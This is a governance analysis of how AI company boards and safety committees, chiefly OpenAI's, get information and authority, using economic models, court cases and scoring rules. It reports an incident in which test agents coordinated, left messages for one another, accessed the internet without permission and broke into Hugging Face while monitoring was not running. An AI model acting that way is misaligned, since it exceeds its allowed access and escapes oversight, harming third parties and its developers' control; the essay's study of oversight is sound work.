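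Researchers would need many of these records. Suppose a veto holder with neither a budget nor an independent reporting line stops 20% of the releases that have serious findings, that adding either one alone leaves the rate at 20%, and that adding both raises it to 40%. Researchers would need about 140 findings under each of the four arrangements, or about 560 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that interaction at the usual 5% threshold. One developer might take years to produce that many, and findings about the same model are not independent. If several developers recorded findings in the same way, collecting enough would be feasible.

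Drug companies could provide an answer sooner. The law gives every quality unit the same power to reject a batch and the same right to a laboratory, but does not set its reporting line. Some units may report to the factory manager and others to a quality executive at headquarters. Manufacturers keep records of each batch, so a researcher with access could compare how often the two kinds of unit reject batches with similar test results, and how often customers later complain about the batches they approve. The best evidence would come from factories that changed the reporting line while keeping the same staff and products.

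Data protection officers would allow the reverse comparison, because they all have the same reporting line by law but their staff and hours vary widely. When a regulator orders a company to give its officer more time or money, researchers could check whether the company then changes more of its plans on the officer's advice. That would show what a budget adds to a reporting line for people who can only advise, not for people who can stop a release.

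OpenAI could study the effect of the reporting line by comparing its test results and release decisions from before and after July 2026, when the line changed but many of the staff stayed. If research leaders now act on a smaller share of similar findings, the old reporting line helped. The Hugging Face incident would complicate the comparison because it made everyone more cautious in the same month, so a fall in that share would be especially worrying.

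## Whether board oversight works without rights to information

OpenAI's directors could move the safety teams out of the research leaders' control if they thought the July reorganisation had been a mistake. To judge that, they would need to know how managers have handled dangerous findings since then, and they learn this mostly from the managers. Managers can therefore end up making most of the decisions that a board has the authority to make.

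### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. Its model has two parties, here a board and its managers, who must choose one of several projects or none. Some projects would be terrible, so an uninformed party will not pick one at random. Each party tries to find out what the projects are worth, but may fail.

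Suppose the board has formal authority. If it learns the projects' payoffs, it picks the project it likes best. If only the managers learn them, they propose their own favourite, and the board approves it because that is better for the board, on average, than doing nothing. In that case the managers have real authority. If neither side learns the payoffs, no project goes ahead.

Let E be the chance that the board finds out and e the chance that the managers do. The board's favourite project is worth B to the board. The managers' favourite is worth αB to the board, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides' interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, a board with the right to decide can expect

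EB + (1 − E)eαB

If the managers have that right instead, their favourite goes ahead whenever they are informed, and the board gets its own favourite only when it is informed and they are not. The board can then expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the value to the board of having the right to decide:

E × e × (1 − α) × B

The value of the right to decide is a product, so it is zero if the board never learns anything. It is also zero if α is 1, because managers then want exactly what the board wants and need no oversight.

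For a numerical case, let B be 10, α be 0.4 and e be 0.9.

| | Board finds out 10% of the time | Board finds out 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers have the right to decide** | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| **Board has the right to decide** | 4.24 | 7.44 |

The right to decide adds 0.54 for the poorly informed board and 3.24 for the well-informed one, so formal authority and information are complements. The poorly informed board approves the managers' proposal 81% of the time. Someone reading its minutes might not realise that the managers had in effect made most of the board's decisions.

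In the model, managers who expect a well-informed board to overrule them have less reason to investigate, because they benefit from their own findings mainly when the board has none. If the managers in the example found out only 60% of the time once the board was well informed, the board's 7.44 would fall to 6.96, still far above 4.24. But an AI developer's board would have to watch for managers who stopped running tests whose results might count against them.

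The result also depends on the board preferring a typical proposal to doing nothing. Suppose 2% of releases are dangerous, a safe release has a value of 1 and a dangerous one has a value of −10. A board that approves every release unseen gains 0.78 per release on average, so it will keep approving. If a dangerous release has a value of −100 instead, approving unseen loses 1.02 per release on average, and the board should refuse every release until managers show that it is safe. Managers then have a strong reason to share what they know, as long as releases need the board's approval.

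### What Delaware courts expect of directors

Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated, have considered what directors must do to stay informed about safety. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and a stockholder sued the directors. According to the complaint, managers had received several reports of contamination in the preceding years. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no procedure requiring managers to pass on such reports.

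In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit against Blue Bell's directors go ahead. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system through which the board monitors the company's most important risks, and for a company that makes only ice cream, food safety is plainly one of them. The directors argued that Blue Bell's managers followed food regulations and reported to the board on operations, but the court did not think this amounted to board oversight of safety.

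The Delaware Court of Chancery reached a similar decision in the Boeing case in 2021, after the two 737 MAX crashes. Shareholders alleged that no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety and that employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the directors. Managers sometimes told the board about safety, but they chose when to do so and what to include. The court held that these occasional reports were no substitute for a system set up by the board itself.

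Both cases settled, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, so no court tried the allegations. The courts also did not decide whether better-informed directors would have prevented the deaths. The cases are relevant here because both boards had full power over management but apparently learned little about the danger until people had died.

The legal standard for board oversight is low, because directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith. A board with a safety committee that met regularly and read its reports would probably meet that standard, even if managers left the worst news out of the reports. OpenAI had no such committee during its 2023 crisis but has one now.

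### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, which had made their job harder. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

McCauley, one of the four directors, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. She said the board had little confidence in the information it received, although it relied mainly on that information to oversee the company. She also said the board did not hear beforehand about the decision to launch ChatGPT.

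Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety policy at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal review panel, had assessed it. She did not consider the model a great danger, but she wanted the company to get used to following its own procedures. Hagey (2025) reports in *The Optimist* that the independent directors learned of the unreviewed deployment from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor after a long board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

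Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had also told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had excused another model from the panel's review. But a law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, rather than out of concern about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his dismissal.

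Up to the autumn of 2023, the directors resembled the poorly informed board in the model. That changed when Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that much of the material came from Murati and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. The directors now had information, although most of it came from a few of Altman's colleagues, and they used their formal authority within weeks.

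The dismissal failed for other reasons. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Sutskever changed his mind and signed the letter. In terms of the four-step chain, the board had at last detected something it considered serious and decided to act, but almost nobody obeyed.

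With more information, the board would probably still have lost that fight, since the employees' shares and Microsoft's offer would have been the same. But it might have been able to avoid the fight. Directors who had known about the skipped review in 2022 could have demanded regular reports from the review panel, a much smaller step that employees would have had little reason to resist. A well-documented case might also have persuaded some of the staff. The law firm found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or advance warning to key stakeholders, and the directors gave the public almost no specifics.

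The crisis therefore supports the claim that formal authority needs complements, but it suggests two possible ones. The board had little information for most of its tenure, and it lacked backing from staff and investors at the end. Even with loyal employees, a board without information would not have known there was anything to decide.

### The powers of the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the crisis. OpenAI (2024) said the committee would make recommendations to the full board and would include Altman. Altman left the committee later that year, and Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware largely confirmed powers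 the committee already had.

The committee's best-known power is to halt a release. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee may also review safety and security practices in both developing and releasing models. On safety and security, the directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says this duty covers every decision the committee makes.

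On paper, the committee has better access to information than Kolter's observer seat suggests. He has a right to receive what the for-profit's directors receive, and the agreement with Delaware also gives the nonprofit access to the company's research, models and employees. If the committee could question any engineer, it would not have to wait for managers to bring a problem to the board. But the agreement describes this access as a way to advance the nonprofit's mission in general, and OpenAI has not explained whether the committee can use it to investigate the company.

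The exact scope of the committee's powers apparently depends on a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain points out that the company's published Preparedness Framework does not mention the halting power, because OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, six months before the attorneys general secured that power. An employee who consulted the framework to find out who could stop a release would get an incomplete answer.

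The committee's members also face some commercial pressure, only partly because the two boards overlap. The nonprofit owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring and will receive more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this reward could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The incentive is weaker than a launch bonus because none of the money would go to the members personally, but the nonprofit they serve would have much more to give away.

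### A committee without visible staff

The right to question engineers is useful only if somebody has time to use it. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive.

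Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. This suggests that he thinks of safety as the work of the company under review. He was answering a question about research staff, however, so his testimony does not prove that the committee has no help.

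The agreements require the company to supply staff, and it may already be doing so, but the contract governing this support is not public. Staff on loan could save the committee a lot of work, but they would later return to the managers they had been checking. Many safety engineers at NASA were in the same position.

Rough arithmetic shows why staff matter. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose the committee has five members who each give it ten hours a month, an invented but generous figure. Spending eight hours on each of 80 incidents would take 640 hours, or nearly 13 months of their combined time, leaving none for reviewing releases. A staff of four could do the same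 work in a month.

Without such help, the committee has to rely on managers to choose which incidents deserve its attention. It is then back in the same position as Boeing's directors, who heard about safety when managers thought they should.

### What people at OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face incident

The models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were taking part in a test of their hacking ability and had coordinated with one another. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack. *Axios'* account of OpenAI's technical report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), lists warnings that the company missed and others that it failed to act on.

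The table combines that disclosure with later reporting. The first entry comes from the *New York Times*, whose findings Marcus (2026) relays in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The later entries come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Not For Private Gain.

| When | What happened | Who is known to have been aware |
|---|---|---|
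| Months earlier | Two employees warned by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Top executives |
| Late May | Staff saw an agent leaving messages for others, and agents using the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | Staff traced suspicious activity to a security test and advised that stopping it "was not required" | The staff who responded |
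| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage; security staff made repairs and the tests resumed | Leaders of the response, who did not know how significant the earlier messages were |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | The security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

The committee does not appear in this record. Nobody has disclosed whether it heard about any of these events before 21 July, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

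The warnings stopped at different places, so no single right to information would have brought them all to the committee. The two employees emailed top executives, who replied that testing had to go ahead quickly for the models to launch on time. An independent reporting line could have let the employees bypass those executives. The *Times* did not name the employees but had seen their emails, which OpenAI's own account does not mention.

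The signs in late May never reached the people who led the response in July. Kolter's right to see whatever the for-profit's directors saw would not have helped here, because the managers who might have told the directors did not understand the problem themselves. The committee would have needed its own people reading the logs or talking to the engineers. Even they might have missed it, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

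The staff who responded on 27 June had the relevant facts but misjudged them. A committee that received their advice the same day might well have accepted it. Information would have helped only if someone on the committee, or working for it, had known enough to disagree.

Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that nothing happens if neither side is informed, so ignorance leads to caution. In the OpenAI incident, however, the tests were already running, and they continued if nobody understood the danger. The committee can refuse to approve a release until it gets more data. Most internal tests presumably do not come to it for approval, in which case it could not have used a refusal to get data about these tests.

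### What has changed since July

OpenAI has announced that the committee will oversee the investigation of the incident, so the committee will be responsible for finding out, among other things, what it should have been told. This oversight would be a stronger check if the committee published its own conclusions.

The nonprofit also appointed Christiano as the second director to sit only on its own board, as the agreements required. The appointment took effect on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by advocates a year after the restructuring. The *Report Card* counts two such directors out of 11 and judges that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

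Christiano's place on the committee may matter more than the count. He helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback at OpenAI, and later founded a research centre on detecting dangerous models. In the model's terms, he should raise the chance that the committee understands what it sees. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard outsiders cannot yet apply to his own committee.

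That could change with the annual report on OpenAI's progress toward its mission, which the agreements also require. OpenAI had not published its first report when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and the first anniversary of the restructuring passed on 28 October. It is unclear whether the company has published it since.

Other people have begun to bring the committee information or to seek information themselves. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October addressed their protest to the committee, among others, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). The outside assessors who started work in November could become another source if their findings go to the committee as well as to managers. In a letter his office released, Rep. Casar complained that OpenAI had not given him the logs of the incident that he had requested.

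California has gone further by suing both OpenAI and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it. Thirteen months earlier, when the restructuring went through, the state's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) promised that the concessions the state had won would ensure that safety came first. Bonta now alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape, broke its own internal policies, and answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports the company's reply that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out for a difficulty every major AI company has identified.

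If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, even a state government has had trouble getting information from OpenAI. The company may well be more open with its own committee than with an opponent in court. But the committee cannot go to a judge as easily as an attorney general can, and its members may not know which documents to ask for.

### Whether the delays or the incident tells more

The main evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's sworn testimony that it twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback. He also described other delays that happened because the committee wanted more data, which fits the prediction that a board can obtain information by withholding approval. On this reading, OpenAI fixed much of what went wrong in 2023, because its overseers can now request a delay, a step far short of dismissing the chief executive, and managers comply.

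In his testimony, Kolter did not give the length of the delays, the models they affected or the number of releases the committee had approved without comment. A lack of pushback could mean that managers respected the committee or that it asked only for what they were happy to give. OpenAI was also defending itself against the claim that it had abandoned its charitable mission, so evidence of a powerful nonprofit committee helped its case. Six months before the trial, Kolter had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or modified a release, because its proceedings were confidential, and the public learned of the two requests only through Musk's lawsuit.

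The count of two requests could also understate the committee's influence. Managers who expect a hard review may fix a model before the committee sees it, and even the most effective committee would then have few delays to report.

On the other reading, the incident shows a committee with extensive powers that made no visible difference when OpenAI lost control of its models. Warnings circulated for at least eight weeks. Someone with the power to require safety measures in model development might have stopped the tests after the outage in early July, or at least delayed their resumption until the company understood the cause.

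This reading goes beyond the evidence. The committee may have known and acted without OpenAI disclosing it. Similar though less serious incidents occurred at Anthropic and Meta, whose boards are quite different from OpenAI's, which suggests that all three companies were bad at containing their models for reasons that had little to do with directors. A fully informed committee might also have failed, as the engineers who had the facts did on 27 June.

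Both readings could be right, because they mostly concern different decisions. The committee may have real authority over releases, where managers need its approval and have to answer its questions, and almost none over internal testing, where neither is true. This is the most plausible account of the public record. It would also explain how the same committee could delay a launch one month and learn of a break-in when everyone else did in another, if that is what happened. Astra's release in early September is the kind of decision over which the committee may have real authority, but OpenAI has not described the committee's part in it either.

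If this account is correct, board oversight works without full rights to information, but only where the company must get approval before proceeding. Extending the approval requirement to the riskiest internal tests would give the committee the same leverage there. It would also add to the work of a committee that may already have too little time, so the requirement would do more good if the committee had staff.

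### Disclosures that would settle it

OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a few records. The table shows what each record would reveal if the committee's power covers internal testing, and if it doesn't.

| Record | If the committee has real authority | If its authority is mostly formal |
|---|---|---|
| What the committee received about the escapes between May and 21 July, with dates | Warnings reached it within days, and it ordered changes | It first heard when the public did, or shortly before |
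| The 2024 document that defines its powers | They cover internal training and tests | They cover releases alone |
| Every formal request, with the model, the length of the delay and what changed | Some long delays to important launches | Short delays to minor ones |
| The committee's staff and its access to company records | People who can search for problems themselves | Directors who read managers' summaries |

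The first record matters most. It could also show a third result, that the warnings reached the committee in May or June and the committee let the tests continue. More access would then be the wrong remedy, and OpenAI would do better to add members with expertise like Christiano's. If the committee was uninformed and also lacked power over testing, fixing only one of these problems would achieve little.

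OpenAI could release most of this, including dates, headcounts and the length of a delay, without exposing any security weakness. Confidentiality helps a committee get frank answers from managers, which is a fair reason to withhold the minutes but hardly a reason to withhold the document that sets out the committee's powers. If the company does not publish these records, California may obtain some of them through its lawsuit, since the nonprofit is a defendant.

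The committee could also test how quickly managers tell it about incidents, without waiting for a lawyer or another accident. It could ask a trusted engineer to report a realistic but invented loss of control through the usual channels, then count the days until a manager told the committee.

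## What interaction between levers does to a ranking

Even if OpenAI published all its safety committee's records, a reformer would still have to decide what to ask for next. The committee might need its own staff more than power over internal tests, or the reverse, and the company may grant only one of them this year. Interaction between the levers can, but doesn't always, lead to the wrong choice if the reformer ranks the options by how much each would add, as most people would.

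### When the order survives

Suppose a company stops a dangerous release only if its testers detect the danger (30% of the time), someone reports it to the committee (40%), and the committee decides to act (50%). All three happen 6% of the time. A testing budget would raise detection to 90%, a reporting line would raise reporting to 80%, and a veto would raise the committee's chance of acting to 75%.

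| Lever | Points added at a company with neither of the others | Points added at a company with both of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Testing budget | 12 | 36 |
| Reporting line | 6 | 27 |
| Veto | 3 | 18 |

Each lever adds far more when the other two are in place, so the levers are strong complements, but they rank in the same order in both columns. If P is the company's present chance of stopping the release and a lever multiplies that chance by m, the lever adds (m − 1)P. P is the same for every lever the company might add next, so the lever with the largest m always adds the most. A reformer who adds levers in that order will have the best available set at every stage.

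An assessor could even score these levers by adding the logarithms of their multipliers. But the assessor can't tell from the ranking how large the gains are. If a veto costs as much as 10 points are worth, adopting it would be well worth it at the second company but not at the first.

The ranking no longer holds if only the weakest step counts, as happens when every step tends to fail on the same difficult releases. The company then stops 30% of dangerous releases before any reform, because detection is its weakest step. The budget adds 10 points, and reporting becomes the weakest step. The veto adds nothing until the budget and the reporting line are both in place, when it adds 25 points. Another company, with good testers and a timid committee, might gain from the veto immediately and gain nothing from the budget.

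### The best three levers

Rankings also fail when some levers interact and others don't. A company might choose among a veto, a protected budget, an independent reporting line and a protected channel through which employees can warn a regulator. The invented figures below show how many more dangerous releases out of 100 the company would stop.

| Levers in place | Extra releases stopped |
|---|---|
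| Budget alone, or reporting line alone | 1 |
| Veto alone | 2 |
| Channel alone | 6 |
| Budget and reporting line | 2 |
| Veto with either the budget or the reporting line | 7 |
| Veto, budget and reporting line | 30 |
| Channel added to any of these | 6 more |

The best single lever is the channel, and the best pair is the channel with the veto, which stops 8 releases. But the best three levers are the veto, the budget and the reporting line, which stop 30. Any three that include the channel stop 13 at most. A reformer who adds the next best lever each time will therefore find the best single lever and the best pair, but will end up with three levers that stop 17 fewer releases than the best three.

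Testing the levers in pairs would not reveal the mistake. The three internal levers are worth a total of 4 when adopted separately. Combining the veto with the budget adds 4, combining it with the reporting line adds another 4, and combining the budget with the reporting line adds nothing. These figures sum to 12, slightly less than the 13 from a set that includes the channel. The three internal levers together are actually worth 30, because another 18 is gained only when all three are in place.

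How much this matters depends on how many levers the company will eventually adopt.

| Levers adopted so far | Next best lever each time (channel, veto, budget, reporting line) | Internal levers first (veto, budget, reporting line, channel) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 | 30 |
| 4 | 36 | 36 |

If the company will stop after one or two levers, the reformer should begin with the channel. If it will adopt all four, both routes give the same result, but leaving the reporting line until last makes the company much less safe in the meantime. If it will stop at either one lever or three, starting with the internal levers is better when the chance of reaching three is above 4 in 21, or about 19%.

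### Dividing the credit

One might hope to fold all these interactions into a single number for each lever. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to do this in 1953, for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. A lever's Shapley value is its marginal effect averaged over every order in which the company could adopt the levers. For lever i out of n,

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [f(levers before i, and i) − f(levers before i)]

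where the sum runs over all n! orders. Four levers have 24 orders. The channel adds 6 in every one of them and makes no difference to the others, so the six orders of the three internal levers are enough to work out the rest.

| Order of adoption | Veto adds | Budget adds | Reporting line adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, budget, line | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Veto, line, budget | 2 | 23 | 5 |
| Budget, veto, line | 6 | 1 | 23 |
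| Budget, line, veto | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Line, veto, budget | 6 | 23 | 1 |
| Line, budget, veto | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **12** | **9** | **9** |

With the channel's 6, the values add up to 36, which is what the company gets from all four levers. That makes the Shapley value a reasonable way to divide credit afterwards. A foundation that paid four groups to campaign for one lever each could use it to judge what each group contributed, without rewarding whichever group happened to finish last.

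Ranking levers by Shapley value is a poor guide to what a company should do next. The channel has the lowest Shapley value, yet a company with no levers gains most by adopting it. The reporting line's value of 9 is a weighted average of gains of 1, 5 and 23, and no company gains 9 from it. A company that already has a veto and a budget gains 23 from adding the reporting line, but the average also includes orders in which the reporting line comes first, which that company can no longer follow.

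The values also depend on how the assessor lists the levers. Suppose the assessor splits the budget into staff and computing power, each useless without the other. Their combined value is 12.7, compared with 9 for the undivided budget, and the veto's value falls from 12 to 9.8. The budget now ranks above the veto, although the company has not changed.

### When strengths should offset gaps

People who score companies face a related choice about how far to let a strong lever make up for a missing one. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to ranking countries, illustrates this with two imaginary countries and four equally weighted indicators.

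| Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 2.14 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. It lets a strength offset a weakness, but less than the average does, whereas the minimum depends only on the lowest score. The geometric mean also rises more when a country improves its worst indicator. Adding one point to one of the first country's low scores raises its geometric mean by 19%, whereas an extra point raises the second country's by only 4%.

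As the OECD explains, the weights in a sum act as exchange rates, which set how much of one item makes up for the loss of another. Assessors usually choose them instead to show how important each item is. A sum is valid only if the exchange rate between any two items does not depend on the rest. The four-lever example breaks this condition, because the budget is worth a sixth as much as the channel at a company with no other levers, and almost four times as much at a company with a veto and a reporting line.

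Changing the rule for combining scores can change a ranking substantially. The OECD recalculated an index of technological achievement for 23 countries, keeping the weights equal. Switching from the sum to the geometric mean replaced Finland with the United States in first place, lowered South Korea from fifth to sixteenth, and raised Belgium from fourteenth to ninth.

The United Nations made this change in its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. In 2010 it replaced the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, considers arguably the most significant innovation in that year's report. The purpose, according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, was to stop treating the three components as perfect substitutes. In NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a defender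 of the change argued that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should care more about improving health than it did before, and that the old formula could not reflect this.

A critic replied in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that the old assumption was dubious but the remedy created a new problem. Applied to the same data, the new formula gave many countries in sub-Saharan Africa much lower scores than the old one had. One very low component score can therefore make a country look much worse than its other results would suggest. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the low score undermines those other results.

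Whether a strong safety lever can make up for a weak one should depend on what each lever does. Two levers that do the same job, such as an internal and an external audit of the same tests, can reasonably make up for each other, but a generous testing budget cannot make up for a committee with no power to act on the results. An assessor could therefore take the higher or the average of two marks when the levers do the same job, and use a stricter rule when they do different jobs.

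A required set is the strictest option that still reflects a theory of how levers work. The assessor names the levers that need one another and gives no credit for any of them until a company meets a stated standard on all of them. In the four-lever example, a company with only a veto and a budget would get no credit, even though the pair stops 7 releases. This rule suits a regulator who wants companies to complete the set, but it undervalues partial progress.

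### Rescoring three companies

Stelling and colleagues published marks for AI companies' safety frameworks, which let us try these rules on real companies. The table uses the six groups of governance marks, with their original weights.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making (25%) | 44 | 28 | 54 |
| Advice and challenge (20%) | 39 | 48 | 25 |
| Audit (20%) | 50 | 25 | 57.5 |
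| Oversight by the board or another body (20%) | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Culture (10%) | 63 | 20 | 47 |
| Transparency (5%) | 72 | 53 | 72 |
| **Weighted sum** | **49** | **35** | **38** |
| **Weighted geometric mean** | **48** | **33** | **0** |
| **Minimum** | **39** | **20** | **0** |

Anthropic ranks first under all three rules. OpenAI and G42 swap ranks because G42's framework described no oversight by its board or any other body outside management, which counts as a zero, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero.

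G42's zero reflects only what its document says, and a few more words would have removed it. If the framework had mentioned both kinds of oversight just enough to earn 10% for each, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 33, the same as OpenAI's. Under the weighted sum, those two mentions would have added 2 points. A geometric mean therefore gives companies a strong reason to write a sentence about everything. It works better with scores for conduct, which are harder to raise from zero by editing a document.

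The ranking also depends on whether an assessor applies the rule to groups of criteria or to single criteria. Each of the twelve companies scored zero on at least one governance criterion. Anthropic, for example, had no management risk committee. If an assessor took the minimum or the geometric mean across single criteria, all twelve would score zero for governance and there would be no ranking.

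OpenAI can also overtake G42 without any complementarity. The oversight mark is an average of two criteria, a board risk committee and a governing body outside the board. OpenAI got 90% for its committee and 0% for an outside body. Anthropic got 25% on the first criterion and 75% on the second, for its trust. If the two kinds of body do the same job, a company needs only one, and the assessor should take the higher mark. The weighted sums then become 54 for Anthropic, 44 for OpenAI and 38 for G42. Taking the higher mark for audit as well raises all three sums and keeps the companies in that order.

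Required sets give the least stable results. In the next table, a company qualifies if it scored at least 50% on every item listed.

| Required set | Which of the three qualify |
|---|---|
| Board risk committee, risk reporting, external audit | OpenAI |
| Any oversight body, risk reporting, external audit | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Any oversight body, risk reporting, external audit, culture of speaking up | Anthropic |
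| Board risk committee, risk reporting, external audit, culture of speaking up | None |

Each set is defensible, and someone who wanted a particular company to win could probably find a set that ranked it first. An assessor who uses required sets should therefore choose them before looking at the marks, and explain why each item is useless or nearly useless without the others.

The choice of rule affects what a company should improve more than it affects which company is ahead. The table below shows how much 10 more points in each group would add to OpenAI's governance score.

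| Group improved by 10 points | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Advice and challenge | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Audit | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Oversight | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Culture | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Transparency | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, better advice to management would raise OpenAI's score twice as much as a better culture, which here includes protecting staff who speak up. Under the geometric mean, improving culture would raise it slightly more. Under the minimum, only improving culture would raise it. Companies that used these scores to set priorities would pursue different reforms depending on the choice of formula, which few of their managers would notice.

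### The defence of a simple ranking

Supporters of the weighted sum can again cite the lack of measurements. Ranking seven levers by their separate effects takes seven estimates, but allowing for every possible interaction takes 127, one for each combination of one or more levers. Without measurements, an assessor could adjust the 120 additional estimates until a favoured company or reform ranked first.

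The OECD accepts that there is no objective way to choose weights or rules, but it considers such indices acceptable if their makers are open about their choices and test how much the results depend on them. A reader who saw the three companies' sums, geometric means and minimums side by side could be fairly confident that Anthropic's documents describe the best governance, and would know to ignore the order of the other two.

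But adding up the levers' separate values assumes that they don't interact, and that assumption can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose a company will adopt exactly three of the four levers and nobody knows whether the interactions in the example are real. If they aren't, the levers are worth only their separate values of 2, 1, 1 and 6.

| Levers chosen | Releases stopped if the interactions are real | Releases stopped if the levers are additive |
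|---|---|---|
| Veto, budget, reporting line | 30 | 4 |
| Channel, veto, budget | 13 | 9 |

Wrongly assuming that the levers are additive makes the outcome worse by 17 releases, compared with 5 for wrongly assuming that they interact. The three internal levers are therefore the better choice if the chance that the interactions are real is above 5 in 22, or about 23%. A reformer who thinks the bundle will probably fail might still be right to choose it. Weaker interactions or a stronger channel could reverse this conclusion.

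*Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes* (Siggelkow, 2002) models firms that misjudge how strongly their activities affect one another. In the model, mistakes about complements cost firms more than mistakes about substitutes, so a firm should spend more on learning how its complementary activities interact.

A small model, simpler than the full theory, shows how this can happen. A company puts effort x into one lever and y into another, and its payoff is

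x + y − x²/2 − y²/2 + θxy

The squared terms are costs, and θ is the interaction, positive for complements and negative for substitutes. If the company believes the interaction is t, with t below 1, it puts effort 1/(1 − t) into each lever. In every row below, the company's belief is off by 0.25.

| True interaction | Company's guess | Effort on each lever (best level) | Payoff (best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
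| 0.5 (complements) | 0.25 | 1.33 (2) | 1.78 (2) |
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.75 | 4 (2) | 0 (2) |
| −0.5 (substitutes) | −0.25 | 0.80 (0.67) | 0.64 (0.67) |
| −0.5 (substitutes) | −0.75 | 0.57 (0.67) | 0.65 (0.67) |

When the levers are substitutes, the company loses almost nothing by misjudging their interaction, because its best plan changes little with the guess. When they are complements, a mistake about one lever leads to a mistake about the other, which makes the first mistake larger. The company loses 0.22 if it underestimates the interaction, but if it overestimates it by the same amount, it spends so much that it loses the entire benefit.

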